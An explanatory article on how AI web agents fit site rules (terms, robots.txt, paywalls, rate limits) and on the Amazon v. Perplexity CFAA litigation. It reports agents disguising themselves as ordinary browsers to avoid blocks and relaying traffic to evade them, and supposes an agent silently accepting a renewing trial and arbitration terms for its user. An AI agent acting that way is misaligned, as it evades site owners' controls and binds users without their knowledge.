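# AI agents and the web's rules for human visitors: consent, terms, advertising, paywalls, rate limits and identity

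## What websites assume about their visitors

An AI agent is software built on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that takes steps on the web to carry out someone's request. It might look up opening hours, compare prices, fill in a form or book a table. The agent's user is the person who made the request, and its operator is the company or person that runs its software and servers. "Site" means both the website an agent visits and the website's owner. Sites have long managed their visitors with consent banners, terms of service, advertising, paywalls, and limits on how fast anyone may load pages. The people who designed these devices mostly pictured a person at a screen. Agents now visit in that person's place, and neither law nor custom has settled which of the old rules apply to them.

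### One visit, made twice

Suppose a traveller wants a cheap flight to Lisbon in May. She opens a comparison site and sees a banner asking whether the site and its advertising partners may track her. She thinks for a second and clicks "reject". A line at the foot of the page states that anyone who uses the site accepts its terms, but she doesn't open them. She glances at a hotel advertisement beside the fares. A travel magazine has a paywalled guide to which budget airlines charge for cabin bags, but she decides that £4 a month is too much for one article. She then goes back to the comparison site and tries a dozen dates at four searches a minute, without learning that the site has a limit of thirty a minute.

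The next day she gives the job to an agent. It clicks whichever button removes the banner. It could read the full terms before she had found the link, but it's unclear whether it can accept them for her. Nobody sees the hotel advertisement, whether or not it loads. At the paywall, the agent might use a subscription she already has, give up, or look for the same facts elsewhere. Because it doesn't get bored, it starts on 124 searches, covering all 31 days of May from four airports, and reaches the rate limit within the first minute.

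Each mechanism depends on something that is usually true of people. A consent banner depends on judgement, because a click means little unless the visitor weighed the choice. Terms of service depend on a visitor who can read and agree to them. Advertising depends on visitors' attention. A paywall depends on readers being willing to pay for their own access, and on each subscription serving roughly one reader. A site can set a generous rate limit because people are slow enough that hardly any will reach it.

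Agents lack some of these traits more than others. An operator can slow an agent down by programming a delay. Agents do better than most people at reading the terms, since most people skip them. The user's judgement might carry over if she has told the agent beforehand what she would choose. Human attention is harder to replace, because an advertiser that pays to reach a possible hotel guest doesn't get what it paid for when only software has loaded the page.

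### What reaches the server

Everything a site knows about a visitor starts with the web request. To open a page, a browser or other program (a "client") sends the site's server a short message with the page's address and some labelled lines called headers. The server replies with a three-digit status code and usually some content. A code of 200 means that the request worked, 403 that the server refuses it, 404 that the page doesn't exist, and 429 that the client has sent requests too often. The page first arrives as HTML, a text file that holds its words and structure. The HTML lists images, style files and small programs written in JavaScript, and a browser requests each of these separately. One page view by a person can therefore produce dozens of requests, while a simpler client can request only the HTML.

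One of the headers is the user-agent string, which identifies the client, but the protocol doesn't check that it is accurate. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put test pages on two servers they ran and asked several AI companies' search services questions about them. Requests from OpenAI's service carried the name ChatGPT-User and requests from Anthropic's carried Claude-User, but xAI's service sent the string of an ordinary browser on a Mac. The researchers could trace those requests to xAI only because they had put a tag in every page address they gave out, which normal sites don't do.

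A web server has no built-in memory of who asked for what, so a site gives the browser a short piece of text, called a cookie, which the browser sends back with each later request. Cookies preserve a shopping basket from page to page and let advertising companies recognise the same browser on different sites. Logins usually work the same way. Once the traveller has typed her password, the site sets a cookie that stands for her account, and the server treats whatever presents that cookie as her. An agent working inside her logged-in browser sends the same cookies, so sites treat it as her too. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that reach paywalled pages this way, by steering a logged-in browser or by using cookies that the user has supplied.

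A site can also publish its wishes for automated clients in a public file called robots.txt. The convention dates from a 1994 proposal, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309 in 2022. A site can do little more in the file than allow or disallow a named client on addresses that begin a certain way. For example, it can ask GPTBot to stay out of everything under "/articles/". Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, points out that the file can't separate training a model from indexing a page or answering a live question. A site can only approximate those distinctions where an operator runs separate clients for them, by listing each client by name. The file also can't state a price or verify that a client calling itself GPTBot really is GPTBot. It doesn't block anything, and Belson, in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year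 in Review*, compares its directives to a "keep out" sign. Operators disagree on whether the file applies to a client whose user has just asked for the page.

### Four kinds of automated client

The term "bot" is too broad to be useful here. At least four kinds of client matter, and OpenAI runs one of each, so its products are convenient examples. *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (Elbeyoglu, 2026) tracks all four.

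| Kind of client | What it does | Who is waiting for the page | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | Collects pages in bulk to build a model | Nobody in particular | GPTBot |
| Search crawler | Collects pages in bulk for a search index | Nobody in particular | OAI-SearchBot |
| User-triggered fetch | Requests a page from the operator's servers because a user has just asked something | One user | ChatGPT-User |
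| Browser agent | Clicks and types in a real browser, sometimes logged in as the user | One user | ChatGPT agent |

The crawlers fit the old idea of a bot well enough, but user-triggered fetches and browser agents depart from it in different ways. Some classifications still group those two together. For example, Cloudflare (2026), whose network filters traffic for many sites, puts both under "Agent".

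A user-triggered fetch starts like a browser's request, with one person wanting one page now. But Chen and colleagues also compare the AI service that makes the fetch to a transcoding proxy, which rewrites pages into another format on their way to the reader, and to a shared cache, which keeps a copy and serves it to many people. In their tests, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one account's question from a page they had fetched for another account. So a magazine that charges for each fetch may be paid once for an article that informs many readers. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for half an hour to more than a day. The services also failed to read anything that appeared only through JavaScript, so they would miss many consent banners and advertisements.

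Sites' defences often block pages fetched for a waiting user. According to Elbeyoglu's reading of Cloudflare's data, 62% of requests in November 2026 from ChatGPT-User, which makes such fetches, received an error code in the range that covers refusals and missing pages. The figure for GPTBot, which gathers training data, was 23%. The data don't show whether site owners chose to block these requests or a security product's default settings did it.

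A browser agent has the opposite problem, because it looks too much like a person. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) noted that AI browsers appear in a site's logs as Chrome, load the advertisements, and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep software out. Pattison and colleagues, who argue for giving users' agents wide access, think the resemblance is more than superficial. Older bots mostly did things no human visitor could, such as copying a competitor's whole price list overnight, whereas an operator can confine an agent to what its user could do, and is entitled to do, by hand. But they concede that the same agent can also work at a superhuman pace, and the 124 searches for Lisbon are a small example. A site that knows a client is a browser agent still can't tell from that alone whether it is keeping to what its user could do by hand.

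It also matters where the agent runs. If it runs on the traveller's laptop, its requests carry her cookies and come from her home connection, with her usual network address. If the agent causes a problem, the site may well suspend her account. If the agent runs on the operator's servers, its requests come from a data centre alongside those of thousands of other users, and she has to log in through a machine she doesn't control. The operator can then keep copies of what the agent reads. The site can recognise the operator's traffic as a group and limit or refuse all of it at once.

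That last point holds only if sites can recognise the operator's addresses. Chen and colleagues found that requests from OpenAI and Anthropic came from one or two cloud networks each. Requests from xAI came from more than a thousand networks, and of the hundred they checked by hand, only 38 belonged to hosting companies. A site that filters visitors by data-centre address would have missed most of the rest.

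### Five kinds of norm

People who complain that an agent "broke the rules" can mean different things. The rule may be a law, which applies whether or not anyone agreed to it, or a contract, which binds those who accepted it. A site's terms of service are meant to be a contract. The rule may also be a preference signal, such as robots.txt, which states what the site's operator wants in machine-readable form but which a client can ignore. An access control, such as a login or a block, is a technical barrier that enforces the operator's wishes. Courtesy is considerate behaviour that nobody has written down or enforces, such as not sending too many requests to a small server when it is busy.

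One request can break one of these norms and respect the rest. Suppose the magazine makes its baggage guide free to read but disallows the agent by name in robots.txt. An agent that fetches the guide anyway has ignored a preference signal, but it hasn't bypassed an access control, because there was none. It could have broken a contract only if someone had accepted the magazine's terms, which is doubtful if the agent never logged in.

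If the guide is behind a paywall and the agent is given a subscriber's password, the access control lets the agent in because the password is genuine. This may still breach the site's terms. Pattison and colleagues list "no automated access" and "no credential sharing" among the clauses that platforms now write into their terms.

In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a dispute over a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, American courts treated the same scraping differently under statute and under contract. Pattison and colleagues read the litigation as establishing that collecting pages while logged out could not count as access "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking. But the case also affirmed LinkedIn's right to block automated access that its terms prohibited.

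Courtesy is the easiest of the five to overlook, because a client can fail at it while complying with everything else. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's services typically sent one request for each question, while xAI's sent a median of six, many of them in parallel. Six requests per question won't trouble a large site, but they might trouble a small one if many users ask about it.

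### How much of the traffic is automated

Estimates of the automated share of web traffic differ because they cover different kinds of requests. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), from a company that sells protection against bots, puts the share at more than 53% in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. Chowdhury explains that this figure covers every request to Imperva's customers, including calls to the interfaces that programs use instead of web pages. Cloudflare reported 57.5% for June 2026, but only among requests for HTML. Across all types of requests on Cloudflare's network, the share was 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on the company's public data.

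On Cloudflare's network, machines request more pages than people do, but people still generate most requests overall. Much of the gap between Cloudflare's two figures probably comes from the way browsers load pages. A person's browser follows each HTML file with requests for pictures and scripts, and many crawlers don't.

Very little non-human traffic comes from agents acting for a user. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, says that "agent traffic" crossed a historic threshold when more than half of traffic became non-human, but that figure also includes search crawlers and spam bots. Packer (2026) counted agents separately in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*. Among 9.8 million visitors over 30 days, all of them clients able to run JavaScript, 44% were bots and 0.2% were browser agents. The exact share is uncertain because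 the sample comes from a two-month-old service with a few dozen customers. However, Packer sells agent detection and would have benefited commercially from a higher figure.

User-triggered fetches fall outside that count because they don't use a real browser. Belson puts their growth during 2025 at more than 15-fold in the summary of Cloudflare's annual review and more than 21-fold in its text. They started from almost nothing, though, and crawling for training was 32 times larger at its peak. According to Elbeyoglu's figures, user-triggered fetches rose from 2.2% of all AI-bot requests in January 2026 to 5.1% in October, then fell to 3.6% in November.

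Traffic from browser agents, which click links and fill in forms, has grown even faster. The security firm HUMAN Security measured a rise of 7,851% in a year, as Fortune (2026) reported. After that rise, such agents made up about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), which cites the same firm's report.

Browser agents look more common when requests are counted instead of visitors. In November 2026 ChatGPT agent alone accounted for roughly 7% of the bot traffic in Elbeyoglu's tables. A full browser sends many requests for every page, which may explain some of the gap between that figure and Packer's 0.2%. The agents' behavior may matter more to a site than their number. Packer cites a study of 5.2 million agent sessions by Microsoft Clarity, a web analytics service. A quarter of the sessions reached a checkout, and a fifth submitted a form.

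## Is an agent the user's tool or a separate visitor?

An agent that reaches a checkout is usually working inside someone's account. Suppose the traveller has chosen a flight and tells her agent to buy it through her airline account. The airline has agreed to deal with her, but it's less clear that it has agreed to deal with her agent.

On the tool view, the agent is like a browser. The user visits the site through it, so it inherits her permissions and needs none of its own. If she may look up a fare or change a booking, so may her agent. On the visitor view, the agent and the company that runs it are a third party acting at her request. They need permission from both her and the site, and the site can refuse.

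Both sides use everyday comparisons. Amazon, which brought the main court case on this question, argues that apps which make purchases for customers should respect a business's decision not to take part. It cites delivery apps and restaurants, and online travel agencies and airlines. Its opponent Perplexity, an AI search company with its own browser, accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor", as Customer Experience Dive reported. This comparison doesn't suit the tool view well, because a shop is generally free to turn away a customer's employee. In court, Perplexity compared its agent to a browser, which suits that view better.

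### The delegation principle

Pattison and colleagues have turned the tool view into an argument. They conclude that a user who is entitled to some content or service should be able to reach it through an authenticated agent, with a strong presumption against blocking. The argument has roughly four premises:

1. The user is entitled to the content or service.
2. When she exercises that entitlement through an authorised delegate, the delegate doesn't claim a new entitlement of its own.
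3. The obvious reason to refuse a human delegate is that he may get something he would otherwise have paid for. An AI agent gets no private benefit and would never have been a customer.
4. An agent is in effect the browser that the user has chosen, and a site shouldn't make access depend on the choice of browser.

Pattison and colleagues add the condition that the agent must stay within the scope and purposes the user has set, and within the limits that would apply to the user herself. It would be wrong for the agent to also gather training data for its model's developer.

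The user's entitlement can be hard to define. Anyone may read a page that a site publishes openly, but the traveller's right to use her airline account comes from the airline, which might have granted it to her alone. In that case her entitlement covers only her own use, and the agent can't inherit it. Pattison and colleagues can't settle this by the site's wording, since any site could then defeat the principle by adding a clause. They have to hold that sites shouldn't be able to narrow an entitlement in this way, and their other premises have to support that claim.

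They cite medical surrogates, who decide for patients who can't decide for themselves, to show that a delegate merely carries someone else's authority. Blocking the surrogate amounts to blocking the patient. The comparison is imperfect because a patient's authority over her own body doesn't come from the hospital, and she has no other way to exercise it. If the airline refuses the traveller's agent, she loses some time but can still buy her ticket by hand. The comparison fits better when a user's disability makes a site nearly unusable without an agent.

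The premise about private benefit seems the weakest, at least as worded. Software gains nothing from reading an article, but its operator might. Operators charge for their agents and may keep what the agents read. Pattison and colleagues themselves describe a growing market in which publishers sell AI companies access to articles for answering live questions. An operator that gets the same articles through a subscriber's login gets something it would otherwise have had to buy.

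An operator's profit doesn't by itself make its agent a separate visitor, though. Browser makers earn money too, and nobody thinks Chrome needs an airline's permission to load its site. It matters more whether the operator uses what the site provides, such as articles or account data, for something other than the user's task. The condition about scope already forbids that. So the premise would be sounder as a requirement that operators take no separate benefit from the access than as a claim that agents never do. Whether a given operator meets that requirement is a question of fact, which the site usually can't check.

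Sites may have other reasons to forbid delegation to people. Suppose the traveller's brother logs in to book her flight. The airline loses no sale, since he isn't the one flying. But it can't tell a helpful brother from a thief who has her password, and it won't know whom to blame if he cancels the wrong booking. Both worries also apply to agents. But human assistants book flights through their employers' accounts every day, and few airlines seem to mind. A site that tolerates human help but refuses software should explain why to its users.

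The comparison with browsers is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it has limits. A browser displays a page and waits for the user to act, while an agent chooses the next click, often using a model that runs on the operator's servers. But browsers also do things users don't request each time, such as filling in passwords and blocking pop-ups. The difference seems to be one of degree, and it grows as the user leaves more decisions to the agent. An agent that presses "buy" on a flight the user has picked is more like a browser than one that picks the flight.

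### Amazon sues Perplexity

The courts have had to choose between the two views in a dispute over Comet, Perplexity's browser. Comet runs on the user's own machine, as Chrome does, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of how the Assistant and the browser work together. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser view and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's own browser, already logged in to her account, carries them out. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity said that users' credentials stay on their devices and never reach its servers.

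Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents about a year before the lawsuit, when Comet did not yet exist. Perplexity agreed but later started again, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Much of the dispute was about whether Perplexity disguised its agent. JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking* describes Amazon's allegation that Comet misrepresented itself as Google Chrome. A user-agent string that identified the Assistant would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity decided not to send one. Amazon also alleged that Perplexity continued after several cease-and-desist notices and routed private account information to its own servers, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

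Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025. Its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), described a "trespass" that "involves code rather than a lockpick". The claims that reached the appeals court, however, rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its Californian counterpart, both of which allow private lawsuits. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the CFAA requires Amazon to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what its authorisation covered, that it obtained information by doing so, and that the losses came to at least $5,000 within a year. The Californian statute also covers a person who knowingly causes access without permission.

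Earlier cases were mostly about authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that a bad motive for entering permitted parts isn't enough. Neither this ruling nor the hiQ litigation, which concerned logged-out pages, helped Perplexity much on authorisation, because Amazon's customer accounts are behind passwords and Amazon had told Perplexity to keep out.

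### The precedent for the visitor view

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals decision. Power ran a website that combined people's contacts and messages from several social networks. Facebook users let Power into their accounts, and it used that access to promote itself to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's network address, but Power switched to other addresses.

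The court accepted that the users' consent might have been enough at first, but held that after the letter Power was accessing Facebook's computers without authorisation, whatever the users wanted. The judges compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank doesn't have to let him in just because his friend gave him permission.

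This is close to a statement of the visitor view, and Amazon relied on it against Perplexity, which also had users' permission and a letter telling it to stop. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney applied *Power Ventures* and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while the case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both statutes, according to Mondaq. Her order barred the company from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) took the ruling to mean that a platform can revoke an AI agent's access regardless of user consent.

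The order never took effect, because the courts stayed it while Perplexity appealed. In its opening brief, Perplexity argued that an agent directed to shop on Amazon acts no differently from a person who visits with a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). In its reply brief, it added that neither building Comet nor responding automatically to users' prompts amounted to intentional access by Perplexity, according to MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026). Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law, according to Konnath's *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (2026).

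Several civil-liberties and technology groups filed friend-of-the-court briefs supporting Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed one with Mozilla, EleutherAI and two other organisations. The American Civil Liberties Union filed another with its Northern California affiliate and the Knight First Amendment Institute. EFF argued that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon's servers. It was also concerned about other developers, because fear of the CFAA often comes up when it advises people who build tools for reaching websites in new ways. The Knight Institute was concerned about journalism and research. In its *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the institute's attorney Jake Karr argues that laws like the CFAA shouldn't penalise tools that automate people's access to their own information.

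### The August reversal

On August 4, 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. They thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all, so they did not decide whether Amazon's permission was necessary.

The judges started from the word "access", which the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* had taken to mean entering a computer system or part of it. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally does this, and the judges read "whoever" as a person. However advanced the Assistant may be, they wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it couldn't be the one entering. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the judges didn't think this alone meant that Perplexity had entered Amazon's servers. In their view, the user had entered them with the Assistant's help. They said EFF's brief explained the system most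 clearly.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read a truly ambiguous criminal statute against liability. Amazon's reading could have made criminals of ordinary users who helped Perplexity get in, and the judges doubted that Congress intended this. They rejected the California claim on similar grounds. California's statute defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, but the judges thought liability still depended on which person accessed the computer or caused the access.

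A preliminary injunction also requires a likelihood of irreparable harm, and Amazon had little evidence of it. Amazon had complained that the Assistant made shopping on its site worse, but the judges answered that users who chose the Assistant would blame the Assistant. They also found Amazon's evidence of cyber-risk limited and thought that an injunction would "impair consumer choice". The ruling is narrow, however. The judges wrote that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, including in tort. A footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service with users.

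According to SCC Online, the judges observed that the earlier court in *Power Ventures* had mostly analysed authorisation, not access. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, writes that the decisive fact was that users reached Amazon through their own computers. The judges were careful not to claim too much for Comet, though. They thought its Assistant appeared to do more than collect data passively, unlike the browser extension that a district court had cleared in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which only gathered data Meta had already sent to the user.

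So the Assistant falls somewhere between a browser extension that reads what the browser receives and a company that logs in for itself. The argument from "whoever" rules out the Assistant as the legal actor, but it doesn't rule out Perplexity, because the definition that the judges quoted includes corporations. That leaves open whether the Assistant is the user's tool or Perplexity's, since the user gives the goal and Perplexity's servers choose the steps. The judges gave more weight to the user's part, which is reasonable when everything happens in her browser and on her instruction, but they didn't say how much control by Perplexity would have changed their answer.

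The ruling also does not adopt the delegation principle. Pattison and colleagues wrote before the reversal that a standard was emerging under which an agent needs authorisation from both the user and the platform. The Ninth Circuit neither adopted nor rejected that standard for companies that do access a site, and *Power Ventures* still applies to them.

### The software maker's share

Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, questions the ruling by citing an older case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). As Goldman understands the facts, which are unclear, RMG gave its software to ticket brokers, who used it to buy scarce tickets quickly. RMG continued to help the brokers, for instance by relaying their requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories.

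Goldman asks whether Ticketmaster should have been able to sue only the brokers, if the person who runs the software is the one who acts. He also asks whether the RMG case suggests that Amazon should beat Perplexity after all, but under other laws. He leaves both questions open. He worries that courts will have to examine what each software provider does to help its users, and that a provider which crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" will become the legally relevant actor. He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

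The two cases aren't quite alike, because RMG's relays existed to defeat Ticketmaster's blocks, while Perplexity's servers work out how to carry out a shopping request. But Amazon also accuses Perplexity of concealment, since Comet's requests looked like those of an ordinary browser. Helping users do what they're entitled to do seems different from helping them avoid detection, and Comet arguably does some of each.

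Goldman also notes that if an agent is merely a tool and the user is the one accessing the site, the user may be the one the site can sue. A traveller who thinks of her agent as a browser probably doesn't expect to answer in court for its conduct.

Amazon's best argument, which doesn't depend on any of these precedents, is that website owners are entitled, and best placed, to guard against "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of AI agents that enter secure systems. It made this argument when it asked the court for a rehearing in August, according to MLex (2026). The argument has some merit. When an agent misreads a page and orders too many of an item, Amazon has to handle the returns. Amazon can also see patterns across millions of accounts that no single user can see. If agents made accounts easier to steal, customers who have never used one could also suffer, and a user who permits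 an agent can reasonably accept risks only for herself.

That gives a site good reason to know which agents are visiting and to stop one that misbehaves. It is a weaker reason to exclude every agent, especially for a company that, according to Perplexity, wants to suppress a competing product. Amazon had a chance to show real danger, but the judges found its evidence limited. In August, Amazon also argued that the judges had failed to defer to Judge Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court turned Amazon down on September 10 and left the ruling in place.

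The case went back to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit with a claim that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, as Constantin reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). This is only an allegation, but the judges limited their holding to the record before them, so an error in that record about how the Assistant works would matter a good deal.

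In the same few days, Amazon blocked Muse, a Meta AI assistant that can shop for its users, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. The August ruling had made contract law the more promising route.

### Three ways to run an agent

How well each view fits depends on where the agent runs and what data its operator keeps. An agent that runs in the traveller's own browser, as Comet's does, can do only what her account allows on the airline's site. The tool view fits this arrangement best, and in August the Ninth Circuit more or less adopted it for the purposes of the CFAA. One weakness of this view is that the operator receives pictures of her account pages. The operator is doing what she asked if it uses them only to choose the next click, but it starts visiting on its own behalf if it keeps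 them to study airline prices.

Suppose instead that the agent runs in the operator's data centre and logs in with a password that she has supplied. She gives the same instruction and gets the same ticket. Under the delegation principle, nothing important has changed as long as the operator sticks to her request. The legal result might differ, because the operator's own machines now connect to the airline. McCarthy thinks the decisive fact is that users came in through their own computers, and that is no longer true here. If the airline had sent the operator a cease-and-desist letter, it could fairly say that the situation resembled *Power Ventures*.

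The location of the machine shouldn't decide everything, though. Goldman uses the *Cablevision* case, in which a company ran a video recorder as a remote service, to teach the question of who acts online. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. A court might likewise find that the traveller enters the airline's site from a borrowed computer. But *Cablevision* was a copyright case, and a customer who presses "record" leaves the company much less to decide than one who asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon.

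A better reason to treat the cloud agent as partly a visitor is that its operator may hold the user's login credentials. The operator could then log in without being asked, and one break-in might expose thousands of accounts. In the dispute over Muse, Amazon says the agent appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse "has no visibility" into passwords, which go into secure storage that the agent can use without having access to the passwords themselves. If that is right, the model can't reveal a password, but users and sites still have to trust whoever runs the storage.

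The tool view doesn't fit when an operator serves many users from a single fetch. Suppose a thousand people ask an AI service about cabin-bag fees, and it answers them all from a copy of the magazine's guide that it fetched for the first. The service visited the magazine on behalf of the first person only. Chen and colleagues found services reusing pages across accounts in this way.

If the guide is free, this does limited harm, because the other users could have read it anyway. If the first user's subscription opened it, most of the others may have had no right to read it, and an agent can't exercise a right its user doesn't have. The operator is then closer to a republisher than to a browser. The delegation principle doesn't cover this, because her request for an answer didn't authorize the operator to give the guide to strangers. Neither does the August ruling, which concerned what one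 user's browser did on that user's instructions. The web's protocols have long allowed shared copies, which aren't wrong in themselves, and a site can use a header to forbid storage. But an operator that builds a shared store out of paid pages is acting for itself, and it needs the publisher's permission as well as the subscriber's.

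## Can an agent accept terms of service, and can the terms ban it?

After its defeat in the Ninth Circuit, Amazon turned from hacking law to its terms of service. Terms bind only those who have agreed to them, and when software clicks "accept", it isn't obvious who has agreed to what. This also matters to users, because an agent that can accept terms can also commit them to a subscription they don't know about.

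### How a click becomes a contract

American courts generally look for notice of the terms and an act of assent. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit said that terms bind a visitor who hasn't read them only if the site gives reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the visitor does something that unambiguously shows agreement, such as clicking a button or ticking a box. A person who clicks "I agree" beside a visible link to forty pages of terms has normally accepted all of them, much as she would by signing a paper contract unread.

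Just using a site is weaker evidence of agreement. Lawyers use "browsewrap" for a notice that treats use as acceptance, like the one at the foot of the comparison site, and "clickwrap" for one that the user accepts by clicking a button. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce a browsewrap against a shopper, even though every page linked to the terms and the link was close to the buttons he pressed at checkout.

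That defence is harder to use for someone who knows the terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's software queried a database of domain-name owners every day, and each reply came with restrictions on how Verio could use the data. Verio admitted that it knew the restrictions but argued that it had never agreed to them, since it saw them only after it had the data. A federal appeals court in New York held Verio to them anyway, because Verio had seen them many times and kept querying the database.

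The traveller almost certainly accepted her airline's terms when she opened her account, so her agent works under that contract and doesn't need to accept them again. An agent that reads a public page while logged out may have no contract to break. Pattison and colleagues cite *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), in which a court allowed "logged-off" scraping, as confirming this distinction between logged-in and logged-out use.

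### Contracts made through software

The main American rules on contracts made through software date from 1999 and 2000. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute that state commissioners approved in 1999. It is law only in the states that have enacted it, which are all except New York. Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the software was doing or reviewed the resulting terms. The Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions* is one state's version of that section. A person and an electronic agent can also form a contract, as when someone buys a book from an online shop.

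One of the drafters' examples was a car maker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer. They described such software as a tool with no will of its own, and reasoned that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. In their view, the intention that contract law requires comes from the way people program and use the machine. But they foresaw software that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

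Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in 2000 to cover interstate and foreign commerce, though a state can replace its general rules by adopting UETA. The Act's text in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2004) is more guarded about software. A contract doesn't fail solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, "so long as the action of any such electronic agent is legally attributable" to the person it would bind. This rules out the argument that machines can't make contracts, but whether the traveller is responsible for what the agent did still depends on other law.

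The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It too binds nobody until a country enacts it. According to the UN Information Service (2024), over a hundred jurisdictions have enacted the older UNCITRAL electronic-commerce texts that it supplements. The model law expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems (UNCITRAL, 2024), a description that fits language models better than the example of a parts-ordering computer does. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome does not by itself change this. For a shopping agent, that person would usually be the shopper, although an operator whose software picks both the shop and the product might also fit the wording.

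Europe also has model rules on digital assistants in consumer contracts, which the European Law Institute adopted in 2025. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are now drafting a counterpart for businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026).

### When the software gets it wrong

Suppose the traveller types 11 tickets when she means 1, and the airline's software gives her no chance to catch the mistake. Section 10 of UETA lets her undo the order if she tells the airline promptly, returns what she received and hasn't benefited from it. The airline can't remove this right in its terms.

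But the right covers only mistakes that a person makes while dealing with someone else's software. If her own agent orders the eleven tickets, the drafters treat that as a system error in their comments. Unless she and the airline had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which protects her less. Roughly, one side's mistake undoes a contract only if the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The drafters suggested that sites add a confirmation screen so that people could correct their mistakes, but an agent may click through that screen in half a second, with no benefit to the user.

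Under optional article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law, the airline couldn't rely on an action that the traveller could not reasonably have expected if it knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. An order for 400 seats to Lisbon from a personal account ought to make the airline suspicious, but an order for one extra suitcase wouldn't, so she would probably have to pay for the suitcase.

### An agent takes out a free trial

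Suppose the travel magazine offers a seven-day free trial and US law governs its terms. The traveller asks her agent what budget airlines charge for cabin bags. The agent finds the guide behind the paywall, enters her saved card details, ticks "I agree" and reports the bag fees. It doesn't tell her that the trial renews at £4 a month, or that disputes go to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

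If she had told the agent to sign up for the trial, the tick would almost certainly count as hers. The agent's failure to show her the terms wouldn't help her much, because people who click without looking haven't seen the terms either, and section 14 allows for contracts whose terms no individual reviewed.

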